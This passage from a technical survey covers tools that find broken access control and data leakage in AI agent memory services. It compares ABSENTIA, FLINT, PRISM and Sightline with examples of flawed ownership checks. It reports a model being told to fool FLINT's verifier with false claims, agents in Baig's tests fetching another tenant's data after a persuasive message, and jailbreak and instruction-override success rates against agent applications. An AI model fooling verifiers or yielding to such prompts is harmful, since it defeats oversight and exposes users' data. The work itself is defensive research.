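The researchers tested ABSENTIA on BAC-Bench, their collection of 30 advisories about broken access control in 25 open-source projects. (Liu and colleagues use the same name for a different collection of 46 flaws, meant for testing repairs.) The 30 advisories appeared between July 2025 and June 2026. Half concern a user-controlled key, the flaw in Version 4, and ten concern missing authorization. The projects have a median of 220 routes and 151,000 lines of server code. A security researcher checked every case against its advisory and its fix.

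Seven advisories concern platforms for building or running agents: three in Langflow and one each in Open WebUI, Khoj, Flowise and Aegra. *CVE-2026-44504 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the Aegra flaw as cross-tenant. The Khoj advisory is the one about Notion connections. In Open WebUI, any logged-in user could delete another user's file if it appeared in a shared chat, according to OSV's *GHSA-26g9-27vm-x3q8* (2026). None of these three flaws is in a similarity search. The researchers don't report recall for the seven as a group.

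Each case includes the code before and after the fix. To count as a detection, a report first had to name an affected file or route. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged whether the report described the flaw in the advisory. The model was not told which tool had written the report. A researcher repeated 85 of these judgments and agreed with the model on 81. For the stricter "paired" score, the tool also had to not report the flaw in the fixed code.

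| Tool | Found in vulnerable code | Also cleared after the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL, standard queries | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Semgrep, standard rules | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The same model without the procedure | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| ABSENTIA | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

ABSENTIA's recall was 63%, but with only 30 cases the true figure could plausibly be from 46% to 78%. The model may have seen some of the projects' code in training, but probably not the advisories, because the documented training cutoff for its model family is June 2025, just before the earliest advisory.

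### Reading every route

ABSENTIA and the unstructured agent used the same model, MiniMax-2.5, which a company can run on its own machines. The unstructured agent could take up to 200 steps per project but took 59 on average. In 24 of 30 runs it reported that it was finished, and in the other six it filled its context window. The projects had a median of 220 routes, so it can't have examined most routes closely.

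The researchers then added the parts of the procedure one at a time. In the middle row, an agent reads each route and gives a type of weakness and a reason, but it doesn't state a property or give a request that would break that property.

| Procedure | Flaws found | Reports per project | Precision, judged by a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstructured agent | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One route at a time | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
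| One route at a time, with falsification | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Reading route by route accounts for nearly all the gain in recall. The one extra flaw found in the last row is within the variation between runs. Falsification mainly cuts the number of reports, by about a third.

Falsification probably removes some correct reports along with the false ones. Multiplying the number of reports by precision gives about 48 correct reports per project without falsification and 39 with it. This estimate is rough because the model checked at most 20 reports per project, but a shorter list may therefore leave out real flaws that no advisory has described.

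Other tests support directing a model to particular code. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, two general coding agents flagged 92% and 97% of known flaws, averaged over projects, when the researchers pointed them at one function that handles a request. They also flagged 12% and 23% of the fixed versions. Because the researchers had already chosen the right function, the figures don't show how many flaws the agents would find in a whole application.

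Of the 11 flaws that ABSENTIA missed, three were on routes that its search expressions never matched. For the other eight, an agent read the right route but reported nothing relevant. Repeating both stages with a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, recovered none of the three missing routes. Given the 27 routes that MiniMax-2.5 had found, Sonnet 5 reported 22 flaws instead of 19, but missed at least one that MiniMax-2.5 had caught. A team using this method should therefore check its route list against the framework's own list, if there is one, before paying for a better model.

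### False alarms, repeat runs and cost

The 51% precision comes from another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which read the code and decided whether it supported each report. One of the researchers also judged a sample without seeing that model's answers. Among the reports that both treated as claims about authorization, the researcher confirmed 42% of ABSENTIA's and the model confirmed 50%. The researcher confirmed 43% of the reports written without falsification, so the researcher's judgments do not support the claim that falsification improves precision.

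Either way, at least half the reports are wrong or unsupported. At ten minutes each, 77 reports would take about 13 hours to review. ABSENTIA gives most of them its highest confidence rating, so the ratings don't help a reviewer decide which to check first.

A better model might reduce the false alarms. The researchers also ran ABSENTIA on an artificial Python program with injection flaws, where they knew which cases were safe. It flagged 42% of the safe cases with MiniMax-2.5 and 14% with Claude Sonnet 5, which cost 6.2 times as much. They didn't repeat this comparison for access control, where the model also has to infer the policy.

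ABSENTIA's results can change from run to run. The researchers ran it five times on each of the eight projects with fewer than 100 routes, but did not repeat runs on the larger projects. It found the flaw in every run on four projects, including Khoj, and missed it in every run on two. It found the Aegra flaw in four of the five runs. A single run found 68% of the eight flaws on average, and five runs together found 75%. Repeating the audit would therefore catch an occasional miss but would do little for flaws that the model consistently overlooks.

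A full run cost a median of $44 (range $2 to $316), or about 20 cents per route. Later runs can cost less, because ABSENTIA reuses its verdict on a route unless the route's files or any files they import have changed. At the median commit, it could reuse 37% of its verdicts. It could reuse at least 70% in nine projects but none in eight, because the commit had changed a file that most routes depend on. With reuse, it found 21 of the 30 flaws, so reuse caused no visible loss.

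Reusing verdicts this way could miss leaks in agent memory. If someone edits `memory_access.py`, ABSENTIA re-audits every route that imports it. But a database migration that switches off row-level security changes no file that the routes import. ABSENTIA would probably keep its old verdicts, even though a search that relied on row-level security would now return every tenant's memories. A team could avoid this by forcing a full audit whenever a migration or a database setting changes.

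### Why rules scored zero here and 75% elsewhere

CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the flaws in BAC-Bench. In the ClawAudit study, which measured something different, CodeQL found 75.1% of the later OpenClaw advisories and Semgrep found 66.8%.

| | ClawAudit's test | BAC-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Standard rules plus 77 written from OpenClaw's earlier advisories | Standard rules only |
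| Projects | One | 25 |
| Flaws | All kinds | Access control only |
| What counts as found | Any report in a file that the fix changed | A report that describes the flaw |
| Fixed code tested | No | Yes |

The added rules explain most of the difference. With the standard rules alone, CodeQL found 13.8% of the later OpenClaw advisories and Semgrep found 21.7%, which leaves only the gap between these lower figures and zero to explain.

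Differences in scoring explain some of the remaining gap. Semgrep produced 6,398 reports on the vulnerable code in BAC-Bench. Of these, 66 named an affected file or route, but none described the flaw, so it scored zero. Under the standard that Zhang and colleagues used for OpenClaw, a report in the right file was enough, and Semgrep would very likely have scored above zero. *Suspected Until Inspected* shows how misleading such hits can be. In that study, Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the fixed ones. If it had been tested only on vulnerable code, its recall would have been reported as 17%, even though most of those reports had nothing to do with the flaw.

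The mix of flaws also matters, because OpenClaw's advisories include command injection and other flaws that standard rules target. CodeQL's standard queries found none of the 20 advisories for a user-controlled key (CWE-639) or missing authorization (CWE-862), which agrees with BAC-Bench. Semgrep's standard rules found five, though some may be chance hits.

The zero result is a fair guide for a team that relies on the standard rules to find a missing tenant check. It is weak evidence about rules that a team writes for its own functions, because such a team, like Zhang and colleagues, knows the project's conventions before writing the rules. Nobody has published a test of ClawAudit's rules on BAC-Bench.

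The zero also doesn't apply to products that combine rules with a model. Semgrep now sells one, Semgrep Multimodal, in which rules trace where a value from the request goes and a model judges whether the permission check covers the same record. In a test on four repositories, Semgrep (2026) reports that it had 59.9% recall on ownership flaws, compared with 13.9% for Anthropic's Claude Security with the Mythos model and 11.3% for OpenAI's Codex Security. Claude Security was more precise, at 80.1% compared with 57.5% for Semgrep Multimodal. Semgrep chose the test and profits from the result, but the results fit the pattern in ABSENTIA, where a capable model that chooses which code to read reports few flaws, most of them real.

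### Memory that no web route reaches directly

ABSENTIA starts from web routes, but an agent's memory code is often several steps removed from the route. A single chat route can lead to any tool the model calls, such as `recall_memory`. The auditing agent may follow this chain, since it can open any file. But there may be dozens of tools, and reading them all as part of one route brings back the problem of the unstructured agent. BAC-Bench doesn't separately score flaws in code reached this way.

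Background jobs are even harder to cover. A request started Stigmem-node's faulty expiry job, but a nightly job that summarises old memories has no route, so it would never appear in the map. It also has no caller, so the inspector instead has to state the property as a requirement that a summary stay with the tenant whose memories went into it.

A team auditing an agent could extend the method by listing every function marked `@tool` and every scheduled job as if it were a route. The search expressions can find these markers as easily as they find route declarations. The step is sensible, but no published result shows how well it works.

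It's also unclear how well models recognise ownership flaws in less familiar kinds of record. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested five models on one repository with 27 known ownership flaws, which Semgrep chose because it was the hardest of four repositories. All five models found the same four flaws, in simple functions that handle files or memories. Nineteen flaws were missed by every model. About half of these had authorization logic spread across several functions. Others had the same simple structure as the file flaws but involved documents, prompts or tools.

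Semgrep suggests that the models have learned the textbook case of an insecure file download better than the general principle. That is plausible, but one repository isn't enough to establish it. The models didn't depend heavily on names, since they still reported 78 to 100% of their findings after Semgrep renamed the variables and functions. These results give some reason to expect a model to catch the unguarded fetch in Version 4 of the memory service, but less reason to expect it to notice a search that covers the wrong collection.

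No public benchmark appears to test how well a tool finds tenant isolation flaws in vector-store queries by reading code. The closest studies tested live systems instead. Arceo and Narsing sent queries across tenants to a running system, and Baig and colleagues tested agents against a live MySQL database.

A useful benchmark would include searches without a filter, filters that take the tenant from the wrong source, and namespaces missing from both writes and reads. It would also need each store's settings, which determine whether a search like the one in Version 1 leaks or fails with an error. Some real cases already exist, such as the Open WebUI flaw that Orr found in searches of private knowledge bases, which has a vulnerable release and a fixed one. OSV published the flaw in July 2026, a month after the latest advisory in BAC-Bench.

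## Verifying that a check ties the caller to the record

Some ownership checks look right but restrict nothing. This function deletes a memory:

```python
def delete_memory(request):
    user = authenticate(request.token)
    described = {"id": request.memory_id,
                 "tenant": user.tenant_id}
    if not user.can("delete", described):
        raise Forbidden()
    store.delete(request.memory_id)
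```

The function authenticates the user, tests a permission and stops if the test fails. But it tests the permission against `described`, a description it has just built that always contains the caller's own tenant, and never against the stored memory. If a Birch user sends the identifier of one of Alder's memories, `described` has Birch as the tenant, the test passes, and the last line deletes Alder's memory.

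*Suspected Until Inspected* describes a real flaw with this structure in an open-source business-intelligence platform. Users create personal access tokens, which let programs log in on their behalf. The function that deletes a token passed a record to a permission library, containing the caller's organisation and user identifier and the token identifier from the request. Any logged-in user who learned the identifier of someone else's token could delete that token, even in another organisation. Every automated job that used the token would then stop working.

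When the researchers gave a language model the code and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the permission test. A pattern rule that accepts any call to `can` would pass the function too. The repair is to fetch the stored memory and test that instead:

```python
    memory = store.fetch(request.memory_id)
    if memory is None or not user.can("delete", memory):
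        raise Forbidden()
```

### Four conditions for a valid check

The paper defines a valid check by four conditions. Every path through the function must include a check that meets all four before the access takes effect. The right-hand column shows how often a check failed each condition among 112 previously unknown flaws that the researchers found with FLINT, a tool they built on this definition.

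| Condition | Code that breaks it | Flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The check acts for the authenticated caller | Compares the memory's tenant with `request.tenant_id` | 12 |
| It concerns the accessed record | Judges something other than the stored memory | 41 |
| It stops the request or filters the query on failure | Logs the mismatch and returns the memory anyway | 9 |
| It is strong enough for the operation | Tests for permission to read, then deletes | 5 |

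In another 40 cases, the code had no check. In four more, the check missed some of the identifiers in the request, and in the last one, the request could set a record's owner. So in at least 67 of the 112 cases (60%), a developer had written a check that didn't work.

A permission check can work correctly without tying the caller to a particular record. On one commerce platform, the code checked that staff had permission to edit customers' details, but then looked up the account to edit among all users, including administrators. A staff member with that permission could change an administrator's e-mail address, reset the password and take over the account. FLINT treats such a check as controlling access to the function only, so passing it gives the caller no authority over any record.

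A deletion takes effect immediately, so a check on the next line comes too late, but a read takes effect only when the data leaves the function. The repaired Version 4 of the memory service therefore meets the definition, because it fetches a memory and compares its tenant before returning it.

### Earlier ownership analysers

Older tools took the ownership rules from the structure of the database. *MOCGuard*, by Liu, Shi and colleagues, analysed Java applications. It found the table that holds passwords, then followed keys and data flows to the tables linked to it. It reported queries on those tables that had no ownership check in either the SQL or the Java code. It did not count a check if users could control the value that identified them, which is the mistake in Version 2. In 37 applications it made 180 reports, of which 161 were correct. All 19 false alarms were for reads of data such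 as a product's price, which belongs to the seller but which any buyer may see.

*Detecting Broken Object-Level Authorization Vulnerabilities in Database-Backed Applications* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents BolaRay, a tool for PHP applications that infers four kinds of rule, based on ownership, group membership, a parent record or a record's status. It found 193 flaws in 25 applications, with 54 false alarms. BolaRay skips all reads because it can't tell which information is confidential, so it would not examine memory retrieval. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* argues that fixed rules like these don't suit every application. For example, BolaRay's ownership rule lets only an article's owner update it, but any user may add a "like".

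Neither tool would be easy to apply to a separate vector store. Both start from foreign keys (columns that refer to a row in another table), and a Qdrant collection has none. The approach could work with pgvector, which keeps the memories in ordinary tables.

### A model proposes and a program decides

FLINT uses a language model to supply the knowledge that older tools took from the database, but the model cannot declare an access safe. The model first lists the application's endpoints, which are the functions that serve requests. For each endpoint, FLINT collects the function, the guards in its route declaration and the functions it calls, down to two levels. The model then fills in a form that the researchers call an authorization certificate. For `delete_memory` it would contain roughly this:

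```text
CALLER   user
RECORD   a memory, selected by request.memory_id
ACCESS   store.delete(request.memory_id)     operation: delete
CHECK    user.can("delete", described)       on failure: raises an error
```

Each access and check comes with a line number and an exact quotation from the code. The form has no field for a verdict.

FLINT accepts the listed accesses without proof, because a wrong entry can only cause a false alarm. It counts a check only after a separate program that doesn't use a language model has confirmed it in the code. Other auditing tools based on language models rely on the model for the final decision, according to *Suspected Until Inspected*.

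If the program finds no valid check for an access, it sends the model an objection. The model can respond by citing a check, describing an attack, explaining why no check is needed or requesting more code. In the token example, the model cited no check at first, then cited the permission test to justify the deletion. The program examined that test, rejected it and kept the finding.

FLINT also keeps a finding when the model answers that no check is needed. It would report both `get_memory` and `get_help_page`, which have identical code but different privacy needs. If the model answered that help pages are public, the report on `get_help_page` would move to a lower tier. A person would still have to read it or decide to skip that tier. In a test on five whole applications, this tier had 156 entries, 111 of them from one application with many public pages.

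### Whose value is this?

To confirm a check, the program traces each value in it back to its origin, which may be the authenticated caller, the request, a stored record or a constant. The researchers call this origin tracing. In `delete_memory` it gives the following result:

| Value | Comes from | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `user` | The login | Caller |
| `described["tenant"]` | `user.tenant_id` | Caller |
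| `described["id"]` | `request.memory_id` | Request |

FLINT rejects the check because nothing in the permission test comes from the stored memory. A specific rule covers code that builds a description from the caller's identity and tests that description instead of the stored record. When the researchers switched off this rule, FLINT accepted the model's defence and classified the real token deletion as safe.

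Origin tracing has to classify both sides of a comparison, because a valid ownership check must compare the caller with the record. Ordinary taint tracking would not be enough, because the request's identifier reaches the store in both the flawed and the repaired function. Origin tracing follows values through assignments, function arguments, return values and individual fields. It also tracks each record separately, so if a function checks the memory with identifier `request.a` but returns the one with identifier `request.b`, the check doesn't count for the second memory, even though both came from the same store.

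The published rules give these results when applied to the memory service, if the model lists the accesses. The researchers did not run FLINT on this code.

| Code | What the check uses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 2, tenant from the request body | A tenant from the request | FLINT refutes the filter and reports the search |
| Version 3, tenant from the session | A tenant from the caller | FLINT accepts the filter |
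| Version 4, unguarded fetch | Nothing | FLINT reports the fetch |
| Version 4 with the ownership check | The stored memory's tenant and the caller's | FLINT accepts the check |

Origin tracing also accepts Version 3 when the developer first copies `user.tenant_id` into another variable. A pattern rule that accepts only the exact text `user.tenant_id` would flag that code.

### Authority on every path

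A valid check also has to be in the right place. At each point in the function, FLINT tracks the caller's authority over each record as none (0), read (1), write (2) or full (3). Reading a record requires level 1, and creating, changing or deleting one requires level 2. Comparing the record's owner with the caller gives level 3. A permission test gives the level the model assigns to it, but no more than 1 if its name mentions only reading or viewing.

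Suppose a developer lets a request skip the ownership check:

```python
    memory = store.fetch(request.memory_id)
    if not request.force:
        require_owner(memory, user)
    store.delete(request.memory_id)
```

When `force` is off, the code calls `require_owner`, which either raises an error or leaves the caller with authority 3. When `force` is on, the code skips the check and the caller's authority stays at 0. The two paths merge before the deletion, and FLINT keeps the lower value:

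authority = min(3, 0) = 0

The deletion requires 2, so FLINT reports it. Keeping the higher value would be wrong because an attacker can choose the path by setting `force`. The path where `require_owner` raises an error doesn't affect the result because it never reaches the deletion.

Some exceptions are safe. With the condition `memory.tenant != user.tenant_id and not user.is_admin`, the code refuses everyone except the owner and administrators. FLINT keeps the full authority because a user can't become an administrator by editing the request. FLINT doesn't assess whether administrators should see every tenant's memories, which is a policy question.

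Sometimes the program can neither confirm nor refute a check, for example because the check calls a library whose source code is missing. FLINT then runs the analysis twice, once without the doubtful check and once assuming that it works as the model described. If the first run shows enough authority for the access, FLINT clears it. If neither run does, the access is a definite finding. If only the second run does, the access becomes a "lead" for a person to investigate.

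### Searches and tools that a model calls

The researchers didn't test FLINT on a similarity search, so we can only infer how it would handle one. A fetch request contains the identifier of one record, whereas `store.search(query, top_k=5)` uses an embedding of the user's text to select five records, and the code doesn't show which ones. FLINT's definition covers records selected by a value derived from the request, which includes the embedding, so FLINT should report Version 1, which has no filter. It should accept Version 3, because it evaluates the arguments of a single lookup together and the caller's tenant is one of them.

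The weak point is the model's list, which may be incomplete. The model may list a fetch that uses `memory_id` but leave out a search, even though the request selects records there too. The program then doesn't check the search, and FLINT reports nothing about it.

Filtering after the search would probably cause the opposite error, a false alarm. FLINT accepts a check inside a loop that skips forbidden records, but it stops counting that check once the loop ends. It may well report a function that loops over the raw results, keeps only Alder's memories and returns them at the end, even though that function is safe.

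A tenant identifier produced by a language model is even harder to handle. In the tool form of Version 2, the model fills in `tenant_id`. If FLINT treats `recall_memory` as an endpoint, it should classify the argument as outside input and refute the filter. If it starts from the chat route, it may not reach the tool, because the program chooses the tool only at run time.

A developer might repair the tool by checking that the user belongs to the tenant the model supplies. This check meets all four conditions, so FLINT should clear it. But it still leaves a gap when a user belongs to more than one tenant, like the consultant who works for both Alder and Birch. Baig and colleagues tested this kind of check on a relational database, with a user who was entitled to three hotels' data but was working on only one. In 41 trials, a message included a plausible business reason for fetching another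 hotel's figures. The agents requested those figures in 26 trials, and the check approved all 26 requests. The other 15 trials used three GPT-5.6 models, which never requested the figures.

Nothing in that experiment broke the access rules, because the user was allowed to access all three hotels. The check confirms that the user may see a record, but not that the record belongs to the tenant the current task concerns. An ownership verifier can't detect that mismatch unless the code also restricts access to that tenant, for example by fixing the tenant at the start of the session.

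### What a clearance guarantees

The researchers prove that every path in the analysed code to an access that FLINT clears first passes a check that stops the request or filters the query on failure. The check involves the caller, covers every part of the request that selects the record, and gives enough authority for the operation. A false claim from the model can't clear an access unless the program confirms it.

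The theorem rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the memory service |
| --- | --- |
| A call that the analysis follows really runs that function | The program picks another `search_memories` at run time |
| The expression for the caller means the authenticated user | `authenticate` returns the wrong user |
| An accepted permission function decides what it appears to decide | `require_owner` compares the wrong fields |
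| An accepted filter, or a link from a parent record, gives the stated level | Sharing gives read access, but the model states write access |
| Guards in the route declaration run before the function | The framework runs them in another order |

The third assumption matters most for helper functions. FLINT accepts a call to a helper such as `require_owner` only if the function can abort the request, so it should reject calls to an emptied version. But it might accept a version that compares the wrong two fields and still raises an error, in which case the developers' proof would depend on a broken function.

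The theorem doesn't cover several kinds of access, most importantly any that the model didn't list. Of 43 known flaws that concerned particular records, FLINT missed five, two of them because the certificate didn't list the access. On the five whole applications, FLINT cleared 335 of 786 request handlers. The researchers later found that 10 of the 335 (3%) call code that may read or change data but is outside the collected functions. That count covers only one way an access can be missed.

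The theorem doesn't cover share links, where anyone with the link may see the record, or code that chooses functions by name at run time. It also doesn't cover data that flows through the store. If a Birch user stores a memory labelled as Alder's, clearing Version 3's search is still correct by FLINT's definition, because the filter matches the caller's tenant with the label. The flaw is in the function that accepted the label, which FLINT may report under a separate rule against taking a record's owner from the request. But if a nightly job copies Alder's memories into a summary labelled for everyone, checking who reads the summary won't reveal where its text came from.

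### Results on new and known flaws

The 112 new flaws were in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, including Gitea, Grafana and Strapi. For each flaw, the researchers successfully attacked their own copy of the application, using two accounts with the lowest privileges that would work. Most of the flaws (82) let one user read another's data. This is strong evidence that FLINT finds real flaws in widely used code, but it doesn't measure recall.

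FLINT found one of them by comparing neighbouring functions. In a Mattermost plugin, the functions for deleting and editing a comment checked that the caller owned it, but the function for restoring a deleted comment did not. FLINT flags an endpoint if at least two others have a stronger confirmed check on the same type of record. If an agent's other memory functions all compared tenants, the contrast would similarly suggest a problem in Version 4's fetch.

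To estimate recall, the researchers used 69 pairs of endpoints from 35 code repositories. Each pair contains a vulnerable version and a repaired version of the same endpoint, and a tool should report the first and clear the second. The percentages below are averages over repositories, not pairs, because one repository supplied 15 of the pairs. All the tools used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

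| Method | Vulnerable versions reported | Repaired versions reported | Pairs told apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model alone, given the same code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| The certificate, with its checks mostly taken on trust | 71.0% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| FLINT, all definite findings | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| FLINT, top tier only | 47.9% | 4.5% | 46.2% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
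| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |

FLINT nearly doubles the model's recall but also more than doubles its false alarms on repaired code. Reporting more doesn't fully explain the gain, because FLINT's top tier, where the model reports a definite finding and describes an attack, has about the same recall as the model alone and less than half its false alarms. Verification also matters. When the researchers took the certificate's checks largely on trust (second row), they could tell only a few more pairs apart than with the model alone.

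The two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, did better than FLINT on this test. They could read the whole repository, and they often accepted a repair that FLINT couldn't verify. Both found the token deletion that the model alone missed. Claude Code cost four to five times as much per endpoint as FLINT.

Of 41 flaws the researchers had found themselves, the agents reported 34 and 40, and FLINT reported 33. FLINT identified the exact access an attacker would use in 28 cases, compared with 21 and 23 for the agents. These figures may overstate FLINT's performance, because the researchers developed it while running it on the same collections.

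FLINT finds more vulnerable code partly because it tracks authority along each path. With path tracking, it reported 61 of the 69 vulnerable versions. When the researchers let a valid check count anywhere in the function, it reported 49. In the 12 versions reported only with path tracking, a check existed but came after the access, was on another branch or could be skipped by the request. Path tracking also raised the false alarm rate on repaired code from 17.1% to 27.2%, so the share of pairs in which FLINT told the vulnerable version from the repaired one barely changed.

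The results depend on the model and vary between runs. With a second set of certificates from the same model, FLINT again reported 61 vulnerable versions, but it also reported 34 repaired versions, up from 21. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, FLINT told the two versions apart in only 29.6% of pairs. That model listed no access in 22 of 141 certificates, compared with 6 for the smaller model. The researchers wrote their instructions for the smaller model, which may partly explain the drop.

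### Attempts to fool the verifier

The researchers also tested whether false claims about checks could hide a flaw. They generated 2,926 claims that quoted real code but misrepresented it, for example by presenting the access itself as a check. Four claims cleared an access. All four were in one endpoint that FLINT had flagged for the wrong reason, and they happened to be true. None of the claims cleared an access that the researchers knew to be unguarded.

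The researchers then showed a language model the verifier's objections and told it to get every access accepted. Over 34 rounds it produced 50,903 claims, and none of them got a known unguarded access past the final verifier. In the first round, the model's claims got 3 of 34 known flaws past an earlier version, and the researchers added a rule for every gap they found. They found the last gap in a version they had already declared final, and they expect further attempts could find more.

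This resistance is useful if an attacker can put text into the code that FLINT reads. A comment claiming that a function checks ownership can't clear an access. It could still cause the model to omit the access from its list, which would hide the flaw without violating the theorem.

In another test, the researchers took repaired code and weakened the repair so that the attack worked again. In some cases they replaced the caller with another user, and in others they logged the failure instead of stopping. Of 31 such endpoints, FLINT reported 24, the model alone 14, Claude Code 27 and Codex CLI 30. The differences between FLINT and the agents could be due to chance. The test gives no evidence that coding agents miss these weakened checks more often than FLINT does, so the reason to use FLINT is what it means when FLINT clears an endpoint, not that it finds more flaws.

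### The length of the report

FLINT's reports on whole applications are long. Across the five applications, 385 of the 786 request handlers (49%) had a definite finding in some tier. The researchers read the 24 findings for which the model had described an attack, and judged that eight were real or plausible, seven had little effect and nine were wrong. FLINT reported all five of the applications' known flaws in its upper tiers.

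FLINT costs about 0.6 cents per endpoint, with a median of 36 seconds for the model's work and a tenth of a second for verification. The main burden is the time people spend reading reports. A team could reduce that time by starting with the endpoints that reach memory, but it would have to make sure it included searches, tools and background jobs as well as fetches by identifier.

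## Tracing private data into and out of memory

An ownership check controls who may read a memory, but not where its text came from or where the agent sends it. Suppose Alder runs a shop, and its support agent remembers that a customer, Dana Reeve, lives at 14 Mill Lane, Leeds. An Alder employee asks which courier could collect a parcel from Dana. The memory service correctly returns the address, and the agent enters it into an outside search engine. No tenant has seen another tenant's data, but a search company now has Dana's address. To find such a leak in the code, an inspector has to follow the data beyond the memory service.

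### From memory to a search engine

Shukla, Bellov and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening*, define a leakage path as a chain from a sensitive source to an output:

ℓ = ⟨*s*, *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ, *σ*⟩

Here *s* is the source, *σ* is the sink where the data leaves, and each *v* is a point that the data passes through on the way. The courier question might run through this code:

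```python
def answer(session, question):
    memories = search_memories(session, question)
    prompt = RULES + str(memories) + question
    call = model.invoke(prompt)
    return web_search(call.arguments["query"])
```

`search_memories` is the approved function that filters by the session's tenant, and `RULES` holds Alder's internal instructions to the agent. The model generates a search query from the prompt, and the last line sends it out.

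Every point carries a label with one digit for each kind of sensitive data. With two kinds, personal data and internal instructions, the memories have the label (1, 0) and the rules have (0, 1). A point keeps its own label and adds every label of the points that feed it. In slightly simplified notation:

λ(*v*) = λ₀(*v*) ∨ λ(*u*₁) ∨ … ∨ λ(*u*ₙ)

λ₀(*v*) is the point's own label, the *u*s are the points that feed it, and ∨ gives 1 in a position if any of the labels has a 1 there. For the prompt, (0, 1) ∨ (1, 0) ∨ (0, 0) = (1, 1).

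| Point | Fed by | Label (personal, internal) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `RULES` | Nothing | (0, 1) |
| `memories` | The store | (1, 0) |
| `question` | The employee | (0, 0) |
| `prompt` | All three | (1, 1) |
| `call` | `prompt` | (1, 1) |
| The search query | `call` | (1, 1) |

The query goes to an outside company with both digits set, so a tool should report two leakage paths, one from the memories and one from the rules. Either report may be a false alarm. For example, if the model searches for "parcel collection Leeds", the query doesn't reveal Dana's name, her street, or the rules.

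### What comes out of the model

An analysis can read an ordinary function's body to work out which arguments affect the result, but `model.invoke` has no such body. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL and Semgrep treat the model's reply as opaque and don't mark it as a source. The path then ends at the model call, and neither tool reports the search.

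The opposite choice is to assume that everything in the prompt reaches the model's output. The researchers tested this on 353 pairs, each with one input to a prompt and one dangerous operation later in the program, such as running a command. Reviewers judged that an attacker's text could get from the input to the operation in 110 of them. Assuming it could in all 353 gave 100% recall and 31.2% precision.

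Their own method, PRISM, runs each prompt and asks three language models what happened to each input, using 25 categories, from copied exactly to ignored. PRISM drops an input only if every category assigned to it means that nothing got through, for example because the model refused the request. For the remaining inputs, a language model reads the code and judges whether the reply reaches the dangerous operation. This gave 88 to 94% recall and 70 to 74% precision, depending on which model read the code.

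Most of that gain must come from reading the code after the model call. In the researchers' full collection of 8,119 inputs, the model blocked only 7%. If the share was similar in the test, dropping those inputs would have raised precision from 31% to no more than 34%. The test also traced hostile text entering a program rather than private data leaving it. The question about the model is the same in both directions, but the code after the model call may be harder or easier to follow for private data.

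An overlapping team (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in *Sightline* that 12 to 14% of prompt inputs didn't reach the output in model calls taken from open-source programs. The cautious assumption that every input reaches the output was therefore right about seven times in eight. Their tool, also called Sightline, examines the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier words, and drops inputs that the model seems not to have used. When the researchers set it to miss about 1% of the real flows, it removed 44 to 66% of the false ones.

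This doesn't change much for a single call. Of 100 inputs, about 13 would be false alarms, and Sightline would remove six to nine of them but miss about one real flow. The benefit may be larger in an agent that makes many calls, because unneeded labels accumulate from one step to the next. In recorded tool calls from an agent under attack, Sightline removed half of the unneeded labels, with a miss rate of 3.9%.

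The researchers also proved that weak attention to an input doesn't rule out a flow. A model may barely attend to Dana's address and still use it to choose between two couriers. The reply would then reveal something about the address without containing any of its words.

Sightline also needs a recorded call, and its result applies only to that call. A team can record test calls before release, but a memory that the model ignored in testing may appear in a search query when an employee asks a different question. The 1% miss rate is an average that holds if later calls resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker has reason to send unusual ones. A tool that only reads code therefore has to treat anything in the prompt as something that may appear in the model's output.

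### Scanning, patching and attacking five applications

Shukla and colleagues built a pipeline that scans an agent's code for leakage paths, patches it and then attacks the patched code before deployment. The scan begins with the syntax tree. One pass collects classes, functions, decorators and imports, and a second finds the agents, their tools and the places where they read or write memory. In CrewAI, a toolkit for building teams of agents, the scan looks for classes that inherit from `Agent` and functions marked `@tool`. In LangGraph, which connects functions into a graph, it looks for calls to `add_node()`.

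For each agent, the scan records the prompt, the tools and the memory it can reach. It marks tools that send data out as possible exits, and notes whether each tool parameter accepts free text, a file path, a web address or a command. A language model uses these records to label the sensitive data and list the leakage paths. It also flags memory writes that can be read outside the intended user or session. If an HR assistant saved an employee's bonus with `store.add(text)` and no employee identifier, the model should flag that line.

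The model has to infer the intended boundary, as in ABSENTIA. Unlike FLINT, the pipeline has no separate program to check the model's labels against the code, so it can miss a whole path if the model fails to label a source.

To patch the application, the pipeline may rewrite prompts, remove unneeded tools from an agent, narrow what a tool accepts, or strip sensitive text before it leaves. It then generates attacks on the patched application and runs ordinary tasks to check that they still work. If an attack succeeds or a task breaks, it patches again, up to ten times.

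The researchers wrote three of the five test applications themselves and took the other two from earlier work. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the full process. Basic jailbreaks are attempts to persuade the agent to break its policy, overrides are attempts to replace its instructions, and stress attacks invoke urgency or danger.

| Application | Basic jailbreak | Instruction override | Stress |
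| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E-mail responder | 0% → 0% | 15.3% → 0% | 34.7% → 0% |
| HR assistant | 6.5% → 0% | 22.2% → 0% | 51.0% → 0% |
| Candidate hiring | 0% → 0% | 11.4% → 0% | 26.7% → 0% |
| Trip planner | 7.2% → 0% | 18.9% → 0% | 44.7% → 0% |
| Network monitoring | 10.3% → 0% | 13.2% → 0% | 58.4% → 7.4% |

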